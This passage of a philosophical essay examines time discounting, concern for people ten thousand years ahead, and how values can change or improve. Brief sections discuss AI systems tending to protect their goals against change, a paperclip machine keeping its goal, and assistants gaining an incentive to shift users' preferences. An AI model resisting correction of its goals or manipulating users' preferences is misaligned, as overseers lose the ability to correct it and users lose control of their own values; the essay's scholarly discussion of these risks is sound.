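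Galperti and Strulovici (2015), in *Anticipations and Endogenous Present Bias*, a preliminary paper, object that Becker and Mulligan don't explain why an investment in "the future" should affect each later year by a steadily shrinking amount. They suggest that what a person pictures is her future well-being, which includes her pleasure at looking forward to later years still. If α is her basic discount on future well-being and γ is how vividly she pictures it, the weight she gives to enjoyment t years away is

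γ × αᵗ × (1 + γ)ᵗ⁻¹.

Suppose α is 0.5 and γ rises from 0.25 to 0.6. The weight on next year then rises from 0.125 to 0.3, a little more than double. The weight on the tenth year rises about 22-fold, from about 0.002 to 0.04, because vividness raises the value of every year in between. On this account, a modest improvement in imagination could greatly change how people value distant outcomes, as long as somebody is there in each year to look forward to the next.

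### Holidays, weddings and delayed money

Psychologists call imagining events in one's own future *episodic future thinking*. In 2010 Jan Peters and Christian Büchel published an early experiment on how it affects patience. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes the procedure. Participants list upcoming events, such as a wedding or a holiday, and rate how much each one matters to them. They then choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later, which is shown with the name of something they have planned for the day the money would arrive. The review counts 24 experiments of this kind, 20 of which found that imagining future events reduced discounting.

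Imagining the future has a moderate effect on patience. *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, a meta-analysis by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit of 174 results from 48 articles, found an average difference of 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.55. If patience follows a bell curve, the typical person who has imagined the future is more patient than about two thirds of the people who haven't. The estimate includes unpublished experiments and held up when the researchers corrected for unreported failed experiments. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) found an effect of similar size among 44 people aged 13 to 16. According to *It will be worth it, in the end*, the effect on health choices such as overeating is about as large as the effect on choices about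 money, and in one study people who imagined the future bought fewer calories in a food court.

Better forecasting is unlikely to explain why imagining the future reduces discounting, since reminding someone of her sister's wedding gives her no information about the payment. In *Mix and Match*, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) asked 160 adults to imagine either future or recent events, and found that imagining future events reduced discounting whether or not the events fell at the same time as the payment. Rösch and colleagues cite evidence that events seem more likely once people have pictured them vividly, so people may still feel surer of being paid, though that change of belief would not be very reasonable.

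*Putting prospection into practice* describes an experiment suggesting that vividness matters more than any new regard for the future. Imagining the future reduced people's discounting of future rewards, while recalling the past reduced their discounting of *past* rewards. They seem to have given more weight to whichever period they had just pictured. If imagining the future worked by giving them a reason to respect their later interests, it would be strange for recalling the past to have a similar effect on past rewards. Recalling the past may also affect patience about future rewards, but the evidence is poor. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) found that recalling past events reduced discounting on one standard measure but not on another in the same experiment.

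Evidence from people with amnesia also counts against Böhm-Bawerk's explanation of impatience. Rösch and colleagues report that patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes, who can barely imagine future episodes, discount future rewards no more steeply than other people. They also don't become more patient when experimenters ask them to imagine the future. So although picturing the future can make a person more patient, an inability to picture it doesn't seem to be why people are impatient.

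Most experimenters measure people's choices soon after those people imagine something, or while the reminder is still in front of them, so they can't tell whether the effects last. Leonard Epstein and colleagues reported a longer trial in 2022. They gave 71 overweight adults with early signs of diabetes six months of training in either future thinking or something else, on top of a weight-loss programme. The future-thinking group discounted money less, but did no better on weight or blood sugar. Because they kept practising throughout, the trial shows only that people can maintain the effect with practice. To find out whether their preferences had changed, the researchers would have to stop the training and test them again a year later.

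### The person who collects the money

Some people who take the smaller sum now may picture next year well enough but feel that the person who will collect the money then is almost a stranger. The Decision Lab describes experiments by the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues in which people assigned about as many unpleasant tasks to their future selves as to another person. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the less a person has in common psychologically with a later self, the less reason she has to be concerned about it.

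In a 2011 study, Hal Hershfield and colleagues tested whether they could strengthen this connection. Some participants saw themselves in a virtual-reality mirror as they might look at about seventy, while others saw their present faces. Participants then divided an imaginary $1,000 among several uses. Those who saw their older faces put about $172 into a retirement account, and the others put in about $80. It is hard to say which of the four causes was at work, because an old face in the mirror is both vivid and familiar.

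Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky, also in 2011, changed only what people believed about themselves. Students about to graduate read that graduation either changes a person's identity a great deal or leaves its core the same. Those who read about change were less willing to wait a year for a larger gift certificate. A fixed-view theorist can easily explain this. Perhaps the students always cared about their later selves in proportion to how much they expected to have in common with them, and the passage changed only that expectation.

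In later studies from 2015, Bartels and Urminsky found that feeling connected to one's future self reduced spending only when people also thought about what else the money could buy. Reminders of those alternatives reduced spending mostly among people who already felt connected to their future selves or cared about the future. This may help explain why two voters can read the same reports on the repository and only one changes her vote. Both learn what is at stake, but this matters to a voter's decision only if she cares about the people who would be affected.

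The meaning of connection is less clear across ten thousand years. The citizen will probably still have her sense of humour at seventy, but she has no idea what anyone in the valley will find funny by then, ten thousand years from now. If her concern for them depends on similarity, learning how much languages, religions and families have changed in the past ten thousand years could well reduce that concern.

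### Paying attention to the delay

People can also think harder about *when* something will happen without thinking harder about what it will be like. In *The Fragility of Time*, Ebert and Prelec (2007) argue that people usually pay too little attention to the length of a delay. Someone may treat everything after today as "later", and so discount a payment next week almost as much as one next year.

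They describe the value of a reward at delay t as a fraction of its value today:

f(t) = exp(−(at)ᵇ)

Here a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to time. When b is 1, the formula gives ordinary compound discounting, in which value falls by the same percentage every year. As b shrinks towards zero, the length of the delay matters less. The delay 1/a separates the near future from the far future. Raising b reduces discounting in the near future and increases it in the far future.

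In one experiment, 309 people said how much money today would be as good as $80 after a delay of between a day and a year. Some considered only one delay, while others considered all five, which made the differences between delays obvious. Estimates of b were 0.35 for the first group and 0.57 for the second. In another experiment, 100 students rated restaurant gift certificates that became valid after different delays. The value of b was 0.27 for students who had only a minute to rate 15 certificates and 0.60 for those who had as long as they liked. Telling people to pay attention to the dates also raised b, as did showing the delays visually. Drawing attention to amounts of money in the same ways had no comparable effect, presumably because people notice amounts anyway.

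The table shows what the two values from the restaurant experiment imply for someone whose far future begins after 100 days, a figure chosen for illustration.

| | Value of a reward in one week | Value of a reward in one year |
|---|---|---|
| One minute to decide (b = 0.27) | 61% | 24% |
| Unlimited time (b = 0.60) | 82% | 11% |

With time to think, people cared more about next week and less about next year. This is the clearest experimental evidence that thinking harder can lower concern for the more distant future. If we extended the formula to ten thousand years, far beyond anything Ebert and Prelec tested, a hurried person would value a reward at about one part in 25 million of its present value, and a careful person at one part in a number with 238 digits. Neither would care in any practical sense, but the careful person would care less, which is the opposite of what one might have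 hoped for from reflection.

The careful person judges better by Ebert and Prelec's standard, which is compound discounting. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, notes that economists generally accept this form of discounting, since a person who follows it never reverses her plans merely because time has passed. Philosophers commonly reject all discounting of the future, and would say that the careful person's judgment has improved for next week and got worse for next year. Ebert and Prelec acknowledge that one can argue for complete insensitivity to time, which means giving equal weight to present and future satisfaction. The students in their experiment also thought about delay alone and were not prompted to consider whether it is a good reason to care less.

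### Lives now and lives in a century

Everything so far concerns rewards that people expect to enjoy themselves. In the early 1990s Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked about 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and ones that would save more lives later. The typical respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six in 25 years or 45 in a hundred years.

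Those answers imply that people discount lives by about 7.4% a year over 25 years, and by about 3.9% a year over a century. If the citizen kept discounting at 3.9% a year for ten thousand years, she would prefer saving one person today to saving 10¹⁶⁵ people in the year 12,000. Hardly anyone would accept that preference. Either people's discount rates keep falling as the future gets more distant, or their survey answers weren't about discounting lives.

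Frederick, who co-wrote the review that quotes Pigou, suspected the second. Respondents might have doubted that a programme would save anyone in a century, or assumed that by then somebody would have found a better way to save them. In 2003 he reported that people's answers about future lives depended heavily on how he asked the question. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one a hundred years from now, most said the two were equally bad.

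This makes it hard to infer the citizen's w from a survey. A flat-view theorist will say that people made up an answer to each question, much as students ranked bets one way when choosing between them and another way when pricing them. But Frederick's comparison leaves much less room for doubt about whether the programme works, so it may simply be a better question. If so, many people already believe that the date of a death doesn't matter, and give the future less weight in practice because they expect technology to improve or promises to fail. Better forecasts could then change their votes a great deal without changing their values.

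A 2019 study by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber comes closer to the very long run. It asked people to consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They then had to say whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the difference between the second and third. Someone who thinks mainly of the victims will choose the first difference, while someone who thinks of all the people who would otherwise have lived later may choose the second. In the basic version, about 23% of Americans chose the second. About half did when the question reminded them to consider the long-term consequences, and about 77% did when it also told them that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future.

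The second result is unsurprising, because people who learn that a future would be wonderful have good reason to think losing it would be worse. The reminder is more interesting because it gave people no new facts about what would happen. Most likely, they already cared about the long-term consequences but hadn't thought of them. Dietrich and List would say that a reason had begun to motivate them. But the researchers asked the question right after the reminder, and some people may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Nobody knows how many would have given the same answer if asked a month later without the reminder.

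In 2024 Kyle Fiore Law, Stylianos Syropoulos and colleagues reported four online studies with 823 participants. Participants felt less obligation to and concern for people who would live further in the future. The decline was smaller among participants with more vivid imaginations. This is one of the few findings to connect imagination with concern for future strangers rather than for one's own future rewards. It is a correlation, so it could also arise because people who care more about the future spend more time picturing it.

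### Groups that decide for later groups

In 2014 Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues published an experiment in which, unlike in a survey, people had to give up money to help strangers who came after them. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. If they took more, the next group got nothing. Nobody could repay or punish the earlier players.

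When players decided separately, they almost always emptied the pool, even though most of them took a modest share, because one greedy player was often enough. For example, if four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the next group gets nothing. When all five voted on how much to take and everyone received the median amount, the groups consistently left enough. So a society can neglect later generations even if most of its members care about them. Someone who judged the players' concern only by the empty pools would have badly underestimated it. However, the next generation was only the next set of players, so the game tests generosity to strangers who come later, not concern for the remote future.

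Researchers in Japan have tried giving later generations a spokesman, an approach the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues call *future design*. In an experiment that Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and others published in 2017, groups of three discussed two options, one of which paid more but reduced what later groups could earn. Among ordinary groups, 28% chose the option that protected later groups. When the experimenters asked one member to speak for the later groups, 60% chose it.

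This doesn't show that the other two members changed their minds. Suppose the groups decided by majority vote, and each member independently had a 35% chance of favouring the protective option. The option would win about 28% of the time. If the spokesman always favoured it and the other two were as likely to favour it as before, it would need only one of their votes and would win about 58% of the time. The real groups talked instead of voting, so this is only a rough model. But it produces almost all of the increase without changing anyone's preferences except the spokesman's, and he was following the experimenters' instructions.

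Evidence from Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, hints at a deeper change. In 2015 residents met to plan the town's future up to 2060. Some groups planned as themselves, while others imagined that they were living in 2060 and looked back. Saijo reports that when researchers interviewed some people from the second set of groups months later, they still tended to consider both the present and future points of view. We would expect this if the exercise had given them a reason that stayed with them. But they were describing themselves to researchers who had organised the exercise, and nobody checked their later votes. A better test would be to have residents from both sets of groups vote secretly, a year later, on something that costs them money and benefits only people born after 2060.

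### From next month to the year 12,000

The experiments on money mostly concern delays of a year or less, and the person who waits usually collects the reward herself. They show that how people picture a delay can change their willingness to wait, but they provide much less evidence about w. A person could become perfectly patient about her own money and still care nothing for strangers, and parents who save nothing for their old age sometimes make great sacrifices for their children.

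We also can't get from one to the other by small steps. A mother cares about her children, who will care about theirs. Suppose that each generation counts the well-being of the next at nine tenths of its own, and that a generation lasts 25 years. The weight passed down to people in the year 12,000, 400 generations later, is 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about one part in two billion billion. For the citizen to pay for a better repository for those people's sake, she has to care about them directly. She could do this by accepting a principle that applies to anyone who might drink the water, whenever they live.

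Vivid imagination has another limitation at this distance. An article in Nautilus argues that we shouldn't value something less just because it is harder to imagine, and recommends films and novels to make distant futures more concrete. It is right about the bias, but its remedy can introduce another. Someone picturing her sister's wedding is imagining something that will probably happen roughly as she pictures it, whereas any detailed picture of the year 12,000 is almost certainly wrong. A viewer who pictures *Star Trek* may conclude that the valley's inhabitants will easily clean up the waste, while one who pictures a ruined world may decide that they will have worse problems than poisoned water. Such pictures could raise or lower w, or the harm she expects, without teaching either viewer anything about the valley.

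Becker and Mulligan's model raises a further difficulty, because their consumer imagines pleasures, whereas the citizen has to imagine a leak. If F is −8 in the earlier example, the harm feels like a loss of 4 units when the person makes no effort to picture it. If she puts one unit of effort into picturing it, it feels like a loss of 6, and she has also lost that unit, so she does better to think about something else. Laajaj, in *Endogeneous Time Horizon*, investigates whether poor people similarly shorten their horizon to avoid the distress of anticipating hardship. Some evidence suggests that imagining unpleasant events leads people to devalue the future more, though Rösch and colleagues describe the few direct tests as mixed.

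A person who reads about poisoned wells for a year is therefore not acting like someone who invests in pleasant anticipation. She might be curious, or enjoy geology. But if she keeps reading even though it upsets her, she probably cared about the answer before she knew it. This is some evidence that she already had the concern in a vaguer form, such as the rule about cleaning up after oneself, rather than that the reading created it from nothing.

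Greater understanding can also give her good reasons to be less concerned. She might learn that the rock at A is sound, so she expects less harm while w stays the same. She might learn that the people downhill will probably be much richer than her fellow citizens and could filter the water cheaply. She might also accept, on reflection, an argument that lowers w itself, such as that people owe more to those they live among than to strangers. On the growth view, this could be as much a refinement as raising w would be.

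## Whether a change in basic values can be an improvement

Suppose the citizen still favours Site A because it saves public money, but can foresee that a year of study would make her care about strangers in the year 12,000 and vote for the expensive site. By her present values that vote would waste money, so it seems she should not study. If this reasoning is sound, people should resist any change in their basic values, and a growth theorist who calls some changes refinements is only judging them by the values people hold afterwards.

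### Protecting one's ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any intelligent AI system will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this holds only if the agent foresees what changing its goals would lead to and judges the future by its current goals.

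A citizen could score the state of the world in each future year by the ends she has today, or by the ends she will have in that year, and then add up the scores. If she uses her future ends, she should acquire whatever ends are easiest to satisfy. A pill that made her delighted with any world, even one full of poisoned wells, would be the best thing she could take. Hardly anyone would want that pill, so people seem to judge their futures at least partly by what they care about now.

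In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue that giving up a goal is never a failure to pursue one's goals, because an agent does what the goal requires until it drops the goal, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own. The online discussion of the paper includes the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down cake on Tuesday. A critic answers with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that if she decides not to press it, she makes a mistake at that moment, because she still wants the wall painted and is giving up a necessary means.

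People mostly want cake only for as long as they like it, so Ronya loses nothing if she stops liking it. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue regardless of how she feels tomorrow, she does lose something when her preference changes. The citizen's concern for public money is more like Marian's want, since she would like taxpayers to keep their money whether or not she still cares about them. The argument against change holds for ends like this, as long as she has no doubts about them.

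An agent can occasionally further its current goals by changing them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it.

### When she doubts her ends

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine that wants only to make paperclips but considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it keeps the goal it has. The citizen has more than that to judge by. She may want to save public money and also to value whatever is worth valuing, and she may suspect that she has left something out.

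Suppose, with invented numbers, that Site A saves 10 units compared with Site B but is certain to leak. The leak is a loss of 40 units if the strangers downhill count, and no loss if they don't. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they count, so A is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, B is worth 0, and she favours A. Now suppose that a year of reading and argument would reliably show her whether they count. Four times in five she would stay with A and gain 10, and otherwise she would switch to B and get 0, for an average of 8. By her present standards, the year is worth 6 units. But if the reading would convince her that the strangers count even if they don't, she would always choose B. That is worth 0, less than the 2 she has now, so she should refuse to read.

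This calculation assumes that she can be right or wrong about whether strangers count. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could replace "they count" with "she would accept, after careful thought, that they count", and the arithmetic would be the same. A defender of the fixed view might add that she always had one fundamental want, to value things rightly, and that all her other wants follow from it. But if she would still care about the strangers after losing all interest in whether her values were right, her concern for them no longer depends on that want.

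In *Can We Change Values?*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with Agnes Callard, Robin Hanson says people should doubt their values a good deal, because most of what is in their heads got there quickly and carelessly, from parents or films. Callard raises the objection that Knight considered, that a person can criticise one value only by relying on another. Hanson answers that people question beliefs in the same way, by holding other beliefs constant. He suggests that people check whether their values are consistent across similar cases, and whether acting on a value leads to something they find horrible.

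Hanson's answer is enough for many refinements. The citizen can keep her rule about cleaning up after oneself while she asks why it should cover only neighbours. Callard also objects that such checks rarely go deep, because people stop at whatever they care about most. If anyone can rationally change what they care about most, they must do it some other way.

### Choosing a life one can't yet picture

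In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how someone could rationally decide to have a first child. A childless woman doesn't know what parenthood would be like for her, and it may change what she cares about. If she tries to compare expected utilities, she can't assign a value to parenthood, and she doesn't know whether to use her present preferences or the ones she would have as a mother.

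Ignorance alone might not be a serious problem. Someone who has never tasted durian can ask people who have. The childless woman can ask parents too, but parenthood has changed them. If they tell her it was worth it, they are judging by the values they have as parents, and she wanted to know whether it would be worth it by her own.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that choices like this have no rational answer. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, quotes her as writing that such a choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases". On this view, any advice would arbitrarily favour one of the two personalities. Paul suggests choosing according to whether one wants new preferences. Callard replies that wanting new preferences would be as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child, so it can't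 explain why somebody chose one and not the other.

People also rarely make such changes all at once. Thomason's review of Callard's *Aspiration* describes how future parents imagine having children, read about it and watch other people's children. By the time they say "let's go for it", they have been changing for a while. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because somebody who has looked after a nephew every weekend for a year still doesn't know how she will feel about her own child.

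### Learning to love music

Callard thinks people can rationally work towards a value they don't yet have. On her account, to value something is to believe that it is good, to have feelings about it, to be moved to act on it, and to find all these responses warranted. She once gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary because she thought a good guest should enjoy the meat they served. She calls this *self-cultivation* because she already valued hospitality and could see exactly what she would gain. In *aspiration*, by contrast, a person tries to acquire a new value for its own sake, with only a partial grasp of what is good about it.

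Her example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect the music to relax him or to impress anyone, and these efforts take time and money from things he already enjoys. If he says he is doing it for the intrinsic value of music, he won't sound convincing, because he can't yet appreciate much of that value.

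Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts an objection from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose Bill is trying to learn to love music. If the love he develops follows from values he already had, he hasn't really changed, and if it doesn't, it came from luck or outside influence, so he didn't change himself. Callard answers that Bill measures his efforts against the listener he is trying to become, and corrects himself as he comes to understand that listener better. Philosophers often compare a person revising her beliefs or values to sailors who must rebuild their boat at sea. Callard points out that the sailors could start with a rowboat and end up with an airplane without ever setting foot on land.

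Callard says that Bill acts on a *proleptic* reason, which he can partly appreciate now and will fully appreciate only later. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson (2024) finds this more baffling than helpful. He complains that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them, and that she has replaced the ordinary idea of partly grasping a reason with a strange two-sided one. Wolfson seems right that most beginners have some desire to engage. Bill probably heard something on the radio and liked it. But this doesn't turn his project into self-cultivation, because he can like one tune and still have most of the value of music left to learn, including what to listen for in a string quartet and how much of his life to spend on it.

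Stigler and Becker would say that Bill always wanted music appreciation and is getting better at producing it. A more worrying possibility is that he learns nothing and just gets used to what he plays. One could test for this. If habit explains the change, Bill should like the pieces he has heard most, and a clumsy performance of them should please him about as much as a good one. If he has learned to hear more in the music, he should be able to tell the performances apart, lose interest in some old favourites and like good pieces that are new to him.

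Passing this test would show that Bill responds to something in the music, but not that it is worth caring about. Callard says she is assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. She explains how a change of values can be a person's own work, but people can work to acquire worse values. A recruit to a cult, for example, may also follow mentors, practise daily, resist distractions and look up to the believer she hopes to become.

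### The artist who could become a banker

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would come to love finance and stop caring about art. Voorhoeve scores lives from 0, the worst by the person's own standards, to 1, the best. The artist gives his present life 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80% chance of being a successful artist and a 20% chance of the fate he considers worst, continuing to struggle as an artist but with a banker's preferences. He gives life as a successful banker 0.3, but he would give it 1 if he became one.

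The philosopher Richard Pettigrew wrote a book about choices like this after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he proposes that a person think of himself as a group of his past, present and future selves. The present self temporarily heads the group and makes its decisions, and has to consider what the others value. Future selves deserve some weight because they live with the results. Past selves may deserve some too, if they made sacrifices that put him where he is.

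We can apply this to the artist by averaging the scores. If he stays an artist, all his selves give that life 0.8. If he becomes a banker, his artist selves give it 0.3 and his banker selves give it 1. When the artist selves have a total weight of p, the average is

0.3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.7p.

This is more than 0.8 if p is below about 0.29. Suppose he gives his present self a weight of 0.2 and his past selves none. Banking then scores 0.86, and he should go to business school. If he also gives 0.15 to the younger self who went hungry to pay for art school, banking drops to about 0.76, and he should keep painting. Pettigrew accepts that his proposal leaves the weights partly open, and in this case the choice depends on them.

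He compares giving weight to future selves with voting against one's own narrow interests for the sake of other people. But those other people exist however one votes, whereas the banker exists only if the artist decides to become him, so it is hard to see why the artist would owe him anything. The averaging also leaves out how the later self acquired his opinions. If a drug would turn the artist into someone who gave his life a perfect score, the formula would treat that score the same way as the banker's.

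Voorhoeve is looking for a standard of welfare that a government could use without taking sides about what makes a life good. He thinks satisfying people's preferences can't be that standard, even if we count only the preferences they would have after ideal deliberation. If we judge the artist at each time by the preferences he has at that time, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. So whatever would turn him into a banker counts as more valuable to him than whatever would help him stay an artist. This ignores his present interest in who he becomes. Voorhoeve thinks this interest matters because caring about something usually includes wanting to go on caring. Good friends, for example, take steps to stay fond of each other.

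If we always judge the man's welfare by the preferences he has now, as an artist, we have to say that he would be badly off as a contented banker, and that a chance to become an artist again would benefit him even though he would hate the idea. Averaging his preferences over time doesn't solve the problem. If he had loved art for thirty years and then held a banker's values for ten, he would count as better off for taking evening classes in art appreciation, even though he saw no value in them.

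The dilemma arises only when people change their minds about which preferences are worth having. If someone who cares only about pleasure switches from fish to steak, we can judge both dinners by how much she enjoys them. For the harder cases, Voorhoeve suggests a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and the means to keep or develop the values one wants. A government could use this list, but it can't help the artist choose, because either life could give him most of what is on it.

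### Sour grapes, manipulation and drift

Voorhoeve sets aside changes caused by coercion, damage to the person's thinking or unduly limiting circumstances, since these causes might discredit the later self's opinion. Such changes can also seem very much like growth to the person undergoing them.

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to describe *adaptive preferences*, which people form by ceasing to want what they can't have. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried that poor and oppressed people form such preferences. A girl whose family never let her go to school may say that she doesn't want to, and if we judge by her preferences, she has lost nothing.

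If the fox eats once the branch is bent down, his contempt for grapes depended on their being out of reach. But the girl may have gone without school for so long that she would refuse it even if it were free, so a preference can be adaptive even if it outlasts the limit that produced it. Adapting to a limit is not always bad, either. Callard mentions couples who could not imagine a future without children, found that they were infertile and came to embrace the freedom of a child-free life. They may have stopped wanting children only because they couldn't have them, but they may also have discovered real goods that they had overlooked.

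In *manipulation*, somebody else changes a person's values in a way that bypasses her judgment. A company that wants Site A might show the citizen pictures of future villagers next to pictures of rotting food until the thought of the villagers disgusts her. Values can also drift without anyone manipulating them. Pettigrew cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of their new country. Hanson points out that people can choose whom they spend time with because they expect it to change them, and Callard compares this to taking a pill. That comparison seems hasty, because Bill might spend time with musicians so that they can show him what they hear, and they would then be helping him find reasons rather than changing him without any.

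### Telling growth from its imitations

The easiest test is to ask the person afterwards whether she is glad of the change, but this is unreliable because any process that changes what someone values can also change how she judges the process. The banker and the artist who took the drug are both glad, and a successfully brainwashed person would be too.

Asking people beforehand whether they endorse a change avoids this problem but rules out too much. A man who despises foreigners doesn't want to lose his contempt, and may regard losing it as a kind of corruption. If he had to endorse the change in advance, coming to respect foreigners couldn't count as an improvement. Callard makes the more general point that people can endorse only what they already value. The test works better if it asks people to endorse the method of change rather than the result. The man might agree in advance that he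 should give up opinions that rest on false stories about foreigners, without predicting which of his opinions would remain.

Callard uses a test of *sensitivity to reasons*, which she takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A change is a person's own work if she makes it in response to what she takes to be a reason. Callard admits that some cases are hard to classify, such as someone who starts exercising under pressure from friends, or who gives up meat out of growing distaste. A cult recruit also passes the test, because she can give what she takes to be a reason for every step. We could make the test stricter by requiring that she would reconsider if she heard a good objection. This excludes a recruit who has learned to stop listening, but it also excludes some changes that look like improvements. For example, a father who was indifferent to children may become devoted to his daughter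 the moment he holds her, though no argument caused the change or could reverse it.

A fourth test requires only that nobody forced the change. Compulsory schooling fails this test, though a boy who reads his first novel under threat of detention may love novels for the rest of his life. Callard quotes the philosopher Harry Brighouse, who describes pupils as "coerced detainees" but defends compulsory attendance for the sake of the lives they will lead. The citizen who absorbs her opinions over lunch with geologists passes the test, since nobody forced her to sit with them.

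A change in values can pass all four tests without being an improvement. A recruit could agree beforehand to follow the arguments, listen to every objection, join a cult freely, and be glad afterward that she joined. It would be wrong to call this drift. If she has still become worse, it is because of what she now values, and one has to argue about those values directly.

The stricter test of reasons is the most useful for telling growth from drift, because it depends on what keeps the new value in place. If somebody gave the citizen a good reason to clean up only for neighbours, she would reconsider extending the rule to strangers. Even at the first vote, she would have agreed that she should treat similar cases alike, though where this led might have surprised her. Extending the rule was therefore a refinement by a standard she held at both votes. The artist has no such standard if the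 preferences he would give up and those he would gain share no basis for comparison.

### Advisers who can change what people want

An adviser who chooses what the citizen reads may also influence which values she comes to hold. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for AI systems that assist a person over a long period. If her preferences change only because she learns facts or thinks harder, an assistant can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But they argue that when her values change through drift, transformation or her own choice, the new preferences are in no sense more informed or rational than the old ones. An assistant that serves whatever she currently prefers might then have an incentive to change her preferences. Combining the wishes of her past, present and future selves requires deciding how to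 weight them, and may overlook what makes them one person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go too far in saying that such changes never leave anyone better informed. One of their examples of choosing to change one's values is practising an art in order to appreciate it. If Bill can now hear what makes one performance better than another, he has learned something about music. Their practical worry remains, because nobody has a reliable rule for separating legitimate from illegitimate influence. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for a good assistant, and that developers build assistants to meet those standards instead of simply satisfying the user's preferences. Such a standard might require the citizen's adviser to give her the best arguments for both sites and tell her why it chose those arguments.

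## Whether reflection would lead to one destination

The citizen's rule about cleaning up after oneself covered only her neighbours until she extended it to strangers who will live in the year 12,000. Suppose her brother started with the same rule, read the same reports over the same year and thought about them just as hard, but decided that people owe a clean-up only to those they share a society with, and voted for Site A again. Neither of them has a fact wrong, and each can give a reason for every step. Would they agree if they both kept reflecting for long enough?

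Some philosophers define what is good for a person, or what is right, as whatever she would arrive at by reflecting under ideal conditions. On these theories, a change improves someone's values if it brings them closer to that destination. But the brother and sister may have different destinations, and either of them may have more than one.

### Theories of the ideal reflector

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls described a method for justifying principles of justice. A person starts with judgments she is confident about, such as that slavery is wrong, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she trusts less, and continues until her principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Any judgment can change, so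 the method allows for growth. Rawls asked whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium, but declined to answer.

Richard Brandt proposed a test for single desires in 1979. Under this test, a desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts and logic. A man's dislike of all dogs, caused by a bite when he was four, is irrational if it would fade as he took in how rarely dogs bite. The test treats growth mainly as removing desires. It also has trouble telling a sound desire from a stubborn one, since a childhood fear that no fact could change would pass. Facts might remove a good desire too. For example, an official may stay honest only because he never dwells on what the bribes would buy.

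Peter Railton separated the person who reflects from the person who benefits. In his 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable abroad and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie and his situation, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so those are good for Lonnie. The separation is useful because Lonnie-Plus, who has nothing left to learn, doesn't need a guidebook himself but can still want Lonnie to read one.

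David Lewis argued in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Growth through imagination can therefore add new desires, as when the citizen pictures someone filling a bucket downhill and finds that she wants to care about him. By "we" Lewis meant the speaker and people with similar dispositions, and he did not assume that this group included everyone.

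### Trying to take in every life

Railton's adviser has to know what each of Lonnie's possible lives would be like from the inside. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single viewpoint could include all of that knowledge. Suppose the adviser experiences the lives one after another and remembers each. One might be the life of an Amish farmer who has no idea what other ways of living offer. An adviser who remembers forty years as a jazz singer can't experience that life as the farmer would. The order of the lives would also matter, and even ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

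The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. He would then come to each life fresh, but there is little reason to trust the judgment of someone who has just remembered thousands of lives at once. He might be overwhelmed, or prefer whichever life he recalled most clearly. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people experience lives through their own character. To know what a party is like for a timid person, one has to be timid, and no one can be timid and bold at once. If the adviser has a particular character, he will favour some lives, but without one he has nothing to judge by. Even if he could combine all of Lonnie's possible characters, he would be so unlike Lonnie that it is hard to see why Lonnie should care what he thinks.

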